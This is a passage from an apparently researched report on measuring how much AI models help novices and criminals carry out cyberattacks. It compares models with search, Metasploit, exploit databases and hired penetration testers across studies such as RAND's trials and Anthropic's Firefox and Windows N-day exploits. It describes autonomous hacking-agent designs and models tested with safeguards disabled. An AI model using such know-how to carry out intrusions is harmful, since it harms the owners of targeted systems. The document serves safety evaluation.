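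Internet access is a particularly good comparison here because a script kiddie would otherwise look for working code online. But the experiment measured the value of having suitable code. It provides less evidence about whether novices could obtain that code by themselves, since they would first have to know which steps to ask for.

Che and colleagues also found that, among people who did tasks in both conditions, the weaker performers gained most, closing on average 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may be chance, because people selected for doing badly on one task tend to do better on the next, whatever tools they have.

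### Comparing a model with a professional tool

The reverse-engineering experiment by Basque and colleagues, sometimes cited alongside these studies as evidence of cyber uplift, had a different baseline, which was IDA Pro without AI. IDA Pro is a professional program that turns compiled software back into something close to readable code. The 48 valid participants, 24 novices and 24 experts, each used it to analyse two programs written for the experiment. On one of the two, chosen at random, they also had AI features inside IDA Pro, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

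Using each person as their own control removes much of the noise from differences in skill, but it works only if the two programs are equally hard. Basque and colleagues matched the programs on standard measures of software complexity, then found no significant difference between them in scores from the sessions without AI.

The researchers graded each participant's written explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the time taken. With AI, novices' rate rose by about 98 per cent, to roughly the experts' level, while experts gained little. The AI features were least helpful for finding vulnerabilities. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow because the model had suggested it, and each spent at least 231 per cent longer than average on the function involved.

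The experiment supports the claim that AI helped novices understand programs faster than a leading professional tool did alone. Participants didn't have to turn that understanding into a working exploit, as an attacker would. A search-only group would probably have scored lower than the people using IDA Pro, so the uplift over search would probably have been larger than the uplift over IDA Pro.

### RAND's trial for AISI

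RAND's trial was the largest of these cyber experiments, with 157 participants. Aguirre and colleagues set them challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and separated novices from people with technical training. The AI group had access to five closed models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

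| Gain from access to AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence of uplift as limited because most of the estimates were not statistically significant. That is weaker than a finding of no uplift. If the 18-point uplift were real, 18 more of every hundred novices who tried the easiest chain would complete the attack. The trial divided 157 people by both skill and access to AI, so it was too small to determine whether the uplift was real.

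The figures are also hard to place among the baselines. In the trial's published summary, Aguirre and colleagues describe the control groups only as working "without AI access" and do not say whether these participants could search the web, download exploits or bring their own tools. The safest reading of the 18 points is as a gain over having no AI. If the control groups could not use the web, some of that gain might come from information that any novice could find with a search engine.

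Novices benefited most on the first questions in each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to both basic skills and the motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would have improved performance on every task.

A good tutorial can also provide onboarding, so this uplift may depend heavily on the control group's resources. If the researchers had given the novices without AI a beginner's guide to the tools, the 18-point uplift might have been smaller. Motivation also complicates the comparison, because participants know whether they have AI, and a novice who knows that others have better help may give up sooner. A criminal who expects to make money has other reasons to persist.

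Refusals affected only the AI group, half of whom met them, because search engines do not usually decline to show pages about hacking. An open-weight model with its refusals trained away would have avoided this problem, but the open models of 2025 were less capable than the closed ones. The trial had no group using an open model, so it cannot show whether the lack of refusals would have mattered more than the lower capability.

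### The retest with Claude Code

Four weeks after the trial's publication, RAND reported a second test of the same challenges. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to work around hung processes. People in the original trial had eight hours to work on the challenges.

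After the retest, the trial is still evidence about novices using the chatbots of 2025, but it is no longer a reason to think that AI gives novices little help. A policymaker who relied in June 2026 on its finding of limited uplift would have badly underestimated the tools novices could already use.

Similarly, in biology, Hong and colleagues found no significant gain from AI in completing their core laboratory tasks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed the transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

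The retest had no novice participants and no new control group, so it showed what the AI could do almost unaided but did not directly measure uplift. Comparing its results with the original control group still gives an estimate of uplift. Almost nobody in that group finished the harder chains without AI, so the gain could approach 100 percentage points for a novice who managed to install Claude Code and point it at the target. Sperisen and colleagues note that some people without technical skills may find this setup daunting, although a chatbot can help them through the installation.

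Reusing an earlier control group is more defensible with a search baseline than with most others, because what people can do with web pages alone changes slowly, while AI models change every few months. Researchers could keep the control group's results and rerun only the AI group, if the tasks stay identical and nobody has posted the solutions online. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov et al.) lists standardised task libraries and versioned test infrastructure among the solutions practitioners are developing, and both would make such reuse easier.

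The retest used newer models and had them act on their own instead of advising a person. A study by Tang and colleagues helps somewhat to separate the effects of these two changes. At their 24-hour competition, 41 participants worked with an AI assistant, and the researchers found that poor prompts and missing context often held people back more than the model's reasoning did. When Tang and colleagues ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, the best one scored 4,900 out of 7,700 points, enough for second place against the human teams, and cost about $96. With weaker models, all the agent designs performed similarly badly. Both changes probably contributed to RAND's result, since an agent removes the need for skilled prompting but cannot make up for a weak model.

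Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target, which complicates RAND's timings. That run did not start from the same position as a human participant, so its time should not count as a fresh solve. An attacker's agent could exploit a half-repaired system in the same way.

Claude Code's models are closed, so the retest shows what an open-weight model might soon do, but not that one could do it at the time. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which means they would reach roughly the closed models' April 2026 level between August and November of that year. If so, a novice could by now run a comparable attack, and no developer could refuse the request or close the account.

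Neither RAND study included defenders who noticed the attack and responded. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need them because models now solve the simpler exercises easily. Models are also solving harder *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which testers can safely try a multi-step attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved AISI's most difficult range without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. That range has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in.

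A novice with a search engine would almost certainly fail a task like that, so the uplift over search would equal the model's own success rate, and recruiting a search-only group would add cost without adding information. To measure how much the new model adds, a developer would need to compare it with something that can sometimes break into such a network, like a skilled professional or another model.

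## Metasploit, scanners and exploit databases as the baseline

A novice without AI can use free attack tools that find and exploit some flaws with little skill from the user. The baseline may therefore be high against a system with an old, well-known flaw, but zero against a system whose flaws the tools do not cover. This makes the measured uplift over these tools depend heavily on which flaws researchers choose to test.

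### What each tool does

Some vulnerability scanners check the version of each program against a list of versions with known flaws. Others, such as ZAP, a free scanner for websites, send unusual input to each page and look for responses that indicate a flaw. ZAP can therefore detect unreported flaws if they are of a familiar kind. Most scanners report flaws but leave the user to exploit them.

An exploit database supplies code for particular flaws. Most known flaws have a number in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, and a user can search for code by that number. The user then has to judge whether the code works and adapt it to the target. Much of the code is only a *proof of concept*, which demonstrates the flaw, perhaps by crashing the program, without giving control of the machine.

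Metasploit packages exploits as modules with a common set of commands, so its users have much less work to do. But its collection is much smaller than that of Exploit-DB, a community archive. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) counts 2,628 exploits in Metasploit, 46,991 in Exploit-DB, and 12,644 templates for Nuclei, an open-source web scanner. Many of the exploits duplicate one another or have no CVE number, so the number of flaws covered is lower.

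A flaw in Windows file sharing, CVE-2017-0144, shows the limits of each tool. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a working exploit, and on 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to spread around the world.

| Resource | What it offers against an unpatched machine | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | A report that the machine lacks the fix | Does not break in, and misses a machine behind a firewall |
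| Exploit database | Code that can break in | Has to match the version of Windows, and had nothing to offer before the leak |
| Metasploit | A packaged version of the exploit | The user still has to choose and configure it, and security software may recognise it |

None of the three would get an attacker into a machine with the fix.

A model can choose and configure the exploit for the user. *PentestMCP* (2025) tested four models with common hacking tools, including Metasploit, on a machine with this same flaw. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the flaw and exploited it. Grok 4 identified it but did not find a suitable exploit in Metasploit, and GPT-4o mistook it for a different flaw. A person who ran a scanner and then searched Metasploit for the flaw it reported should have matched the two successful models. For a flaw this famous, the uplift over a competent Metasploit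 user is probably close to zero.

### GPT-4 against fifteen known flaws

The best-known comparison of a model with these tools, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), gave a very different result. It tested GPT-4 on 15 *one-day vulnerabilities*, publicly known flaws that many systems have not yet patched. Fourteen came from the CVE list and affected websites, Python packages and software for managing containers, which isolate programs from one another. The other, ACIDRain, is an attack on how online shops process simultaneous transactions.

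The researchers used 91 lines of code to connect each model to a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search. They gave it each flaw's CVE description and five attempts to exploit the flaw without human help.

| Method | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the flaw's description | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| GPT-4 without the description | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| GPT-3.5 with the description | 0 |
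| Eight open-weight models with the description | 0 |
| ZAP | 0 |
| Metasploit | 0 |

The 87 per cent figure is the share of flaws exploited in at least one of five attempts. Individual attempts succeeded 40 per cent of the time, which is the relevant figure for an attacker whose first failure would alert the defenders. At an average of $3.52 per attempt, a successful exploit cost about $8.80. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, but they estimated the half-hour of expert work instead of timing it.

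Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but exploited only one of them. Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. They suggested that its success might be an emergent capability, one that appears only in larger models, but wanted more research before concluding this.

The models tested are now outdated. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the open models included the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The experiment still matters because people continue to cite the contrast between 87 per cent and zero, and because later studies have repeated its problems.

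### Why Metasploit scored zero

The zeros for ZAP and Metasploit combine two outcomes. Fang and colleagues could not run the tools on several flaws, such as those in Python packages, and counted these as failures. On the rest, the tools ran and found nothing. The paper does not list which flaws fell into each group, describe the settings, or state whether Metasploit had a module for any of the 15.

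Metasploit would probably have scored zero on almost any small set of flaws that researchers chose without regard to its contents, because few flaws have a module and even a skilled operator cannot run one that does not exist. When Akhoundali and colleagues collected their data, the CVE list had 332,207 entries. Even if each of Metasploit's 2,628 exploits covered a different entry, it would cover only 0.8 per cent of them. At that rate, a random draw of 14 CVE entries would include none with a module about 90 per cent of the time. The 15 flaws were not drawn at random, and Metasploit's contributors favour widely used software, but several of the flaws were in obscure programs.

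ZAP's zero is more informative than Metasploit's, because ZAP looks for kinds of fault and does not need an entry for each flaw. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, used 14 flaws, all in web software, which ZAP is designed to scan. Both ZAP and Metasploit again scored zero. If ZAP could find one in five flaws of this kind, it would miss all 14 only about 4 per cent of the time. Its real success rate with the researchers' settings was therefore probably below one in five.

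In the follow-up, GPT-4 had to find the flaws without their descriptions. A planning agent explored each website and sent out specialist agents, each instructed to try one type of attack. Together they exploited 42 per cent of the flaws within five attempts, about twice as many as a single GPT-4 agent. Without descriptions, the single agent had exploited only 7 per cent of the earlier set. Both sets were small, so the difference between its two scores may be chance, but it shows how much a score can change with the selection of flaws even when the model stays the same.

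One of the specialist agents used ZAP, and another used sqlmap, a free tool that automates attacks on databases through web forms. The 42 per cent therefore comes from a model combined with attack tools. Comparing it with ZAP alone is a sound way to measure what the model adds to ZAP, which is uplift over an add-on baseline. It does not show how well the model would perform as a replacement for ZAP.

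### The exploits that were already public

Ten days after the first paper appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf objected to GPT-4's score in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's reference site for CVE entries, linked to each one, and a simple Google search often found them. Since the agent could search the web, Rohlf argued that it had probably fetched these exploits and run them. In that case the experiment demonstrated useful automation, but not an ability to write exploits.

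Rohlf also gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, without web access. It failed because the description omitted a detail that the public exploit contained. This single trial by one person does not prove that GPT-4 never wrote an exploit by itself. Rohlf could not check what Fang and colleagues' agent had done, because they withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request and did not release the agent's code or output.

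Two other pieces of evidence support Rohlf's reading. The Register's report on the paper, published four days before Rohlf's article, mentioned that the agents could follow links in the CVE descriptions. The fall to 7 per cent without the description also fits, because an agent that does not know which flaw it faces cannot look up the exploit. GPT-4 exploited only one of the five flaws it identified for itself. However, identifying a flaw in general terms may leave out details that the CVE description supplies, so the fall is also consistent with Fang and colleagues' explanation.

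The follow-up study comes closest to a reply. In it, Zhu and colleagues manually ensured that the agents did not search for the flaws, so the team's 42 per cent is good evidence that GPT-4 could exploit some flaws without copying a published exploit. The specialist agents did have five or six documents each about their type of attack, and they performed worse without them. The follow-up does not answer Rohlf's criticism of the 87 per cent, because it changed the flaws and the design as well as the access to search.

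In the terms used in this report, Fang and colleagues gave an add-on baseline to only one side. The model had web search and published exploits, and the control condition had neither. Rohlf's count allows a rough correction. Suppose that a skilled person without AI could get all 11 public exploits to work and could exploit none of the other four flaws:

- Baseline of Metasploit alone: 87 − 0 = 87 percentage points of uplift.
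- Baseline of published exploits: 87 − 73 = about 13 percentage points.

A novice would do worse than the skilled person. If, hypothetically, a novice could get only 60 per cent of the public exploits to work, the baseline would be 0.60 × 73 = 44 per cent and the uplift would be 43 points. The eight open-weight models had the same web access and still scored zero, so in 2024 they were less useful to an attacker than searching for the flaw's CVE number.

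Rohlf went further and called the idea that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity a "false narrative." It was fair to doubt the evidence available in April 2024, but later models have made that doubt outdated.

### How many known flaws have public exploit code

Eleven in 15 is far above the typical share. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites Householder and colleagues' study of 75,807 CVE entries, 4 per cent of which (3,164) had public exploit code. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the share by 28 October 2026 was between 2 and 5 per cent, depending on the group of flaws. Fang and colleagues' set probably had so many public exploits because they kept only flaws that they could reproduce, which is much easier when someone has already published working code. Rohlf suspected that this preference for reproducible flaws was the main reason the results could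 mislead.

Commercial counts are higher. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found public or functional exploit code for 19 per cent of the flaws it recorded in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws numbered in 2025, and the number of flaws with exploits was 16.5 per cent higher than the year before. It attributed much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or did not work. These companies search more widely than the academic studies, and they may also count code that is useless to an attacker.

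Searching by CVE number can also miss existing exploits. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) describes people who published exploit code before the flaw had a CVE number and never went back to add it. It also describes links to websites that have since closed. For one flaw, the CVE entry appeared three months after the exploit report. An attacker who searched by software name might find code that a researcher searching by CVE number missed.

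Exploit code often appears quickly if it appears at all. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) looked at serious flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited by real attackers. Among those with public code, the code appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. Householder and colleagues found a median of 2 days but a mean of 91, because a few exploits appeared very late. A baseline that includes published exploits therefore has to specify a date. For a given number of days after disclosure:

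*coverage = flaws with public exploit code by that day ÷ all flaws in the test*

*baseline success rate = coverage × share of those exploits that the attacker can get working*

The second formula assumes that the attacker fails whenever no exploit is public. This is reasonable for a novice but wrong for a professional, who can write their own exploit.

Published exploits can matter to attackers even when they cover few vulnerabilities, because a criminal who does not care whom to rob can search for victims whose flaws match the available code. One old flaw may be enough if thousands of machines remain unpatched. Experiments that assign the target therefore understate how useful Metasploit and exploit databases are for opportunistic attacks. Assigned targets are more realistic for an attacker who wants to get into one particular organisation.

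Public code is also a poor guide to the tools some criminal groups have. VulnCheck reports that 56.4 per cent of the flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025 first came to light because attackers were already exploiting them as *zero-days*, before the software's makers knew of them. About a third of the year's ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. A control group limited to Exploit-DB would not have had these groups' tools.

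### Later comparisons of models and tools

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports a result similar to ZAP's but interprets it more cautiously. It compared language models with the free edition of Semgrep, which uses rules to search source code for patterns associated with flaws, on WordPress plugins. Semgrep found none of four known flaws, although it reported 19 other possible problems. The models found three of the four, with detection rates of up to 63 per cent. The paper notes that better rules might have raised Semgrep's score. Four flaws are also too few to establish how often either method succeeds.

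The choice of flaws can favour the scanner just as strongly. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) measured how many flaws language models found out of a reference set defined by Snyk's own scanner, Snyk Code, so the scanner scored 100 per cent by construction. The models missed some of the scanner's findings and reported others that the scanner had not, including a harmless piece of test code that resembled a database flaw. Snyk sells the scanner and so has a commercial interest in recommending both, but the disagreement between them is a good reason to include an experimental group that has both.

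Many studies of hacking agents leave out the tool group and compare agents with one another. *PenForge* (2026) reports exploiting 30 per cent of 40 web flaws, against 10 per cent for the best earlier agents. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates Metasploit. On Metasploitable 2, a practice machine with deliberate flaws, it succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts, against 49 and 19 per cent for two earlier AI systems.

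These results show which agent is best, but not what a model adds to the tools. Metasploitable 2 is designed as a target for tools like Metasploit, so a person with moderate experience would probably succeed on nearly all seven services in the test. Li and colleagues also found that models often gave names of Metasploit modules that do not exist, and corrected these by matching them against a list of 3,253 real names. A person choosing from Metasploit's search results would not have this problem.

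Newer models need less help of this kind. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) tested agents on a flaw in the Apache web server that was disclosed in 2021. Several systems running DeepSeek's V3.2 model succeeded only some of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified and exploited the flaw more reliably. The study still recommends connecting agents to an up-to-date database of flaws, because a model's training data has a cutoff date. If an agent has such a database, any human control group should have it too.

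### Building a fair tool group

Researchers need to choose the flaws before they look at what the model or the tools can do. CISA's list of exploited flaws is a good source because it consists of flaws that attackers have used. It had 1,513 entries when Akhoundali and colleagues counted them. A random sample from the list avoids deliberately favouring the model or the tools, but it does favour well-known flaws, so an experiment about obscure software would need a different source. Researchers should also report which flaws the tools covered and give separate results for covered and uncovered flaws.

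The group then needs tools that suit the targets, with modules and scanner templates updated to the chosen baseline date. ZAP is suitable for testing websites, and a network scanner such as OpenVAS or Nessus for testing office computers. If the model receives a login for a website, the scanner should have the same login so that it can reach the pages that require one. Default settings are suitable if the baseline represents a novice, but if it represents an experienced attacker, the operator should be free to change them and write custom rules.

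A tool also needs a person to use it, and attackers act on a scanner's results themselves. Fang and colleagues leave that person out when they call the scanners "strictly weaker" than GPT-4 because they cannot exploit flaws autonomously. The fair comparison is between a person with tools and either a person with a model or an agent working alone. The person's skill should match that of the attacker under study. A novice might get a short tutorial on Metasploit, like those that are free online, while the person representing a criminal group should be someone who uses Metasploit for a living.

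The model and the baseline tool need the same number of attempts, the same time limit and the same definition of success. Five attempts help a model, whose output varies from run to run, much more than a scanner that repeats the same checks. The comparison favours the scanner if it only has to report a vulnerability correctly while the model has to break in, but it favours the model if a scanner with no operator also has to break in.

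The rules for the group with the model matter as much. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of hacking agents, prohibited scanners such as OpenVAS and Nessus that would complete most of the task without the agent, but allowed agents to run a public exploit for a named CVE entry. This is a sensible way to isolate the agent's contribution, but it would underestimate what a real attacker could do, since an attacker could also give the agent a scanner.

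The cleanest design has four groups. The success rates below are invented:

| | Without attack tools | With attack tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10% | 50% |
| With the model | 55% | 75% |

Access to the model adds 45 percentage points for people with no attack tools. Adding the model to the tools gains 75 − 50 = 25 points, and using it instead of them gains 55 − 50 = 5 points. A study could therefore report a large uplift or almost none, depending on whether it compared the model alone with no tools or with the tools alone. For most attackers, 25 points is the best estimate of uplift, because the tools are free and attackers would use them with the model.

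### Building a fair published-exploit group

A group that is allowed to use public exploits also needs a library of them. Researchers can save a copy of Exploit-DB, the relevant GitHub projects and the links from the National Vulnerability Database on the baseline date, and give the same copy to the groups with and without the model. Both groups can then work without live internet access, so nobody can find newer exploits or a solution to the exercise. To build the library, researchers should search by software name as well as CVE number.

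Researchers should test each exploit in the library against the target before the experiment starts and record which ones work. The tests have to run on isolated machines because some public code may contain malware. Some exploits do not work, but they should stay in the library because a real attacker has to sort through them too. Removing them would spare the control group that sorting and make the measured uplift too small.

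Participants need enough time to adapt exploit code to the target. A model may help novices most at this step, since it can explain an error message or change a setting that the exploit's author assumed readers would understand. A control group with access to exploits lets researchers measure this help separately from the value of the exploits.

A model may have learned published exploits during training, which would give it part of the exploit database in every condition, including the one without the library. Using a saved library cannot fix this. Fang and colleagues reduced the problem by including 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of them. Testing on recent flaws reduces the risk of memorisation, but these flaws are less likely to have public exploits, which lowers the baseline. Reporting results separately for flaws with and without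 a public exploit shows how much of the uplift comes from each.

### Before anyone publishes an exploit

Just after a fix appears, exploit databases usually have no exploit for the flaw, but attackers can find it by comparing the software before and after the change, which is called *patch diffing*. Developers of open-source software often publish the fix before they announce the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 CVE entries with a fix on GitHub and found that in 97.1 per cent of cases the fix was public before the entry, by a median of 18 days.

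Anthropic measured how well its models could use this period. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave six models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model had the changed code and versions of the program with and without the fix, but no internet access. The researchers also removed the test that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had written for each flaw, since the test might show how to trigger the flaw. The models therefore could not copy a published exploit, which was the condition Rohlf had asked for.

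The models first had to crash the unfixed program without crashing the fixed one. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, did this for 14 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Opus 4.5 for 2. The models then had to turn a crash into an exploit that read a secret file the program should not have been able to reach. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each.

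The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The models had to work from the compiled programs before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notice. The 21 flaws let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it, and all of them became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 and gained full control with 8. No other model gained full control with any. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each.

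Xiao and colleagues had no control group, so the uplift depends on what we assume an attacker could otherwise have done. A novice with Metasploit and an exploit database would have had nothing to run on the day of the fix. Against that baseline of zero, the uplift from Mythos Preview would be 44 percentage points for the Firefox flaws and 38 for the Windows ones, if the novice could set up the model as the researchers did. Anthropic assumes a novice could when it concludes that a lone operator needs "no specialized expertise", since no novices took part. The researchers gave Mythos Preview three tries at each exploit and counted a flaw as exploited if any try worked.

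A skilled attacker mostly gains time. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. They contrast this with Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, which typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update. Mandiant's figures are only a rough baseline, because they come from different flaws and include time when nobody was trying to exploit them.

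The exploits would be only part of an attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, so an attacker would usually also have to escape the protections around the engine. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has access to the machine. Xiao and colleagues add that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take further time and resources.

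Real attacks have changed less so far. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93 to 23.43 per cent. Some of those flaws may have been exploited earlier than anyone has noticed, and few attackers could have had a model as capable as Mythos Preview during those months. The figures therefore do not contradict Anthropic's results, but they are a reason not to forecast attacks directly from the 8 exploits out of 18 fixes.

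## Hired attackers as the baseline

Free tools usually don't include a working exploit on the day a patch comes out, but an attacker with money can hire someone who knows how to break in.

Cyber evaluations compare models with skilled people for two purposes. Researchers often give a professional and a model the same task to see how much of the professional's work the model can do, which measures the model's capability. Comparing a model with a hired attacker measures uplift, because a would-be attacker could hire that person if the model did not exist. Suppose a professional breaks into 90 of 100 systems and a model into 60. The model is weaker than the professional, but all 60 are a gain to someone who could never find or afford a professional.

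Experiments almost always use vetted professionals as the baseline because they are much easier to hire than criminals. Professionals, unlike criminal sellers, sign consent forms, accept ordinary pay and stop when the researchers tell them to. Paying a criminal to attack a real victim would also be a crime. But vetted professionals are more reliable than most criminals a stranger could hire, and their pay doesn't include any premium a criminal would charge for the risk of prison. Both differences make hiring an attacker look like a better alternative to the model than it is, so the model's uplift looks smaller.

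### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Most comparisons with professionals use practice exercises, but Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a live network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They recruited ten penetration testers, people organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The target was a large research university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. Each tester received a student-level account and a flat fee of $2,000, and was asked to work for at least 10 hours.

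The researchers built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands out work to other models and a separate component checks their findings before submitting them. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing the work. Lin and colleagues scored each participant by adding up the findings:

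*score = sum of (technical complexity + severity weight) for each valid finding*

The severity weight ranged from 1 for an informative finding to 8 for a critical flaw. Participants earned more for exploiting a flaw than for only confirming that it existed.

| Participant | Rank among the 15 that found anything | Score | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 of 13 |
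| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 2 | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 25.4 | 3 of 3 |

ARTEMIS's second place does not depend much on the scoring formula. The same version would have placed third if ranked by the number of valid findings.

Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 an hour for a professional, a rate based on an average American salary of $125,034. But the $18 version, which uses GPT-5, beat five of the ten professionals. The version that beat nine cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional rate. Neither figure is what a customer would pay for a short job, and the testers in the study earned up to $200 an hour.

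An attacker also cares less about the score than about getting in. All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access. By that measure, no agent could have shown uplift in success over a hired professional of this quality, only a saving in time or money.

The test was easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. However, it was harder in that the rules banned phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files), which a criminal could use. Ten hours is short for work that usually takes one to two weeks. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that ten people are too few for a proper statistical test. The models date from 2025, so a current agent would probably do better.

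The agents and the professionals missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because the agent worked from the command line. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned when their browsers refused to load its page. A criminal who already has these skills would therefore gain most by using the agent alongside their own work, and the study had no group that did so.

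Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS's code, arguing that this added very little risk because others had released similar tools and such tools are easy to build. Their baseline for that decision was the existing agents, and they used the ten professionals only to measure ARTEMIS's performance.

### The NeuroGrid contest

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in which human-only teams and teams with AI agents competed on the same 36 challenges. *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, Hack The Box's analysis of the results, covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of these, 441 human-only teams (46 per cent) and 87 AI teams solved at least one. Hack The Box gives the AI teams' rate as 73.3 per cent, although 87 out of 120 is 72.5 per cent.

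| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% of each | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% of each | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% of each | 1.69 times |

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. In the top 5 per cent, AI teams were about four times faster.

The figure of 3.2 is an average of the ratios for each challenge, which gives hard challenges a lot of influence. Suppose that AI teams solve one challenge 50 per cent of the time and human teams 25 per cent, and that the rates on a harder challenge are 6 and 1 per cent. The ratios are 2 and 6, which average 4, but the overall solve rates are 28 and 13 per cent, a ratio of 2.2. Among NeuroGrid teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without, a ratio of 1.7.

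A bigger problem is that teams chose for themselves whether to compete with AI. Hack The Box calls the contest a controlled comparison, but nobody assigned teams at random, and a team that arrives with a working hacking agent is unlikely to be typical. In *Neurogrid CTF*, the entrant 0ca (2025) described finishing fifth with BoxPwnr, an agent that solved 38 of the 45 flags. 0ca solved nothing by hand, but launched the agents and told them to continue when they gave up. Few casual players could have brought such an agent. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, so the average human team is a weak stand-in for a professional, let alone for a criminal who sells attacks.

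In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, but only 54 teams in the whole event had agent accounts. Stronger teams were more likely to have adopted AI, so their results do not show how much AI helped.

NeuroGrid is more useful as a record of how AI teams ranked at a particular date. In a similar contest in April 2025, the best AI team finished just outside the top 20 of 403 human teams, according to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*. At NeuroGrid in November, the best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges that the winners solved.

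### Measuring tasks in expert hours

Other researchers use professionals to measure how long a task takes and then ask how long a task a model can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in expert working time, at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50 per cent. Researchers time people on many tasks, run the model on the same ones and fit a curve. A common form is:

*success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

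Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half.

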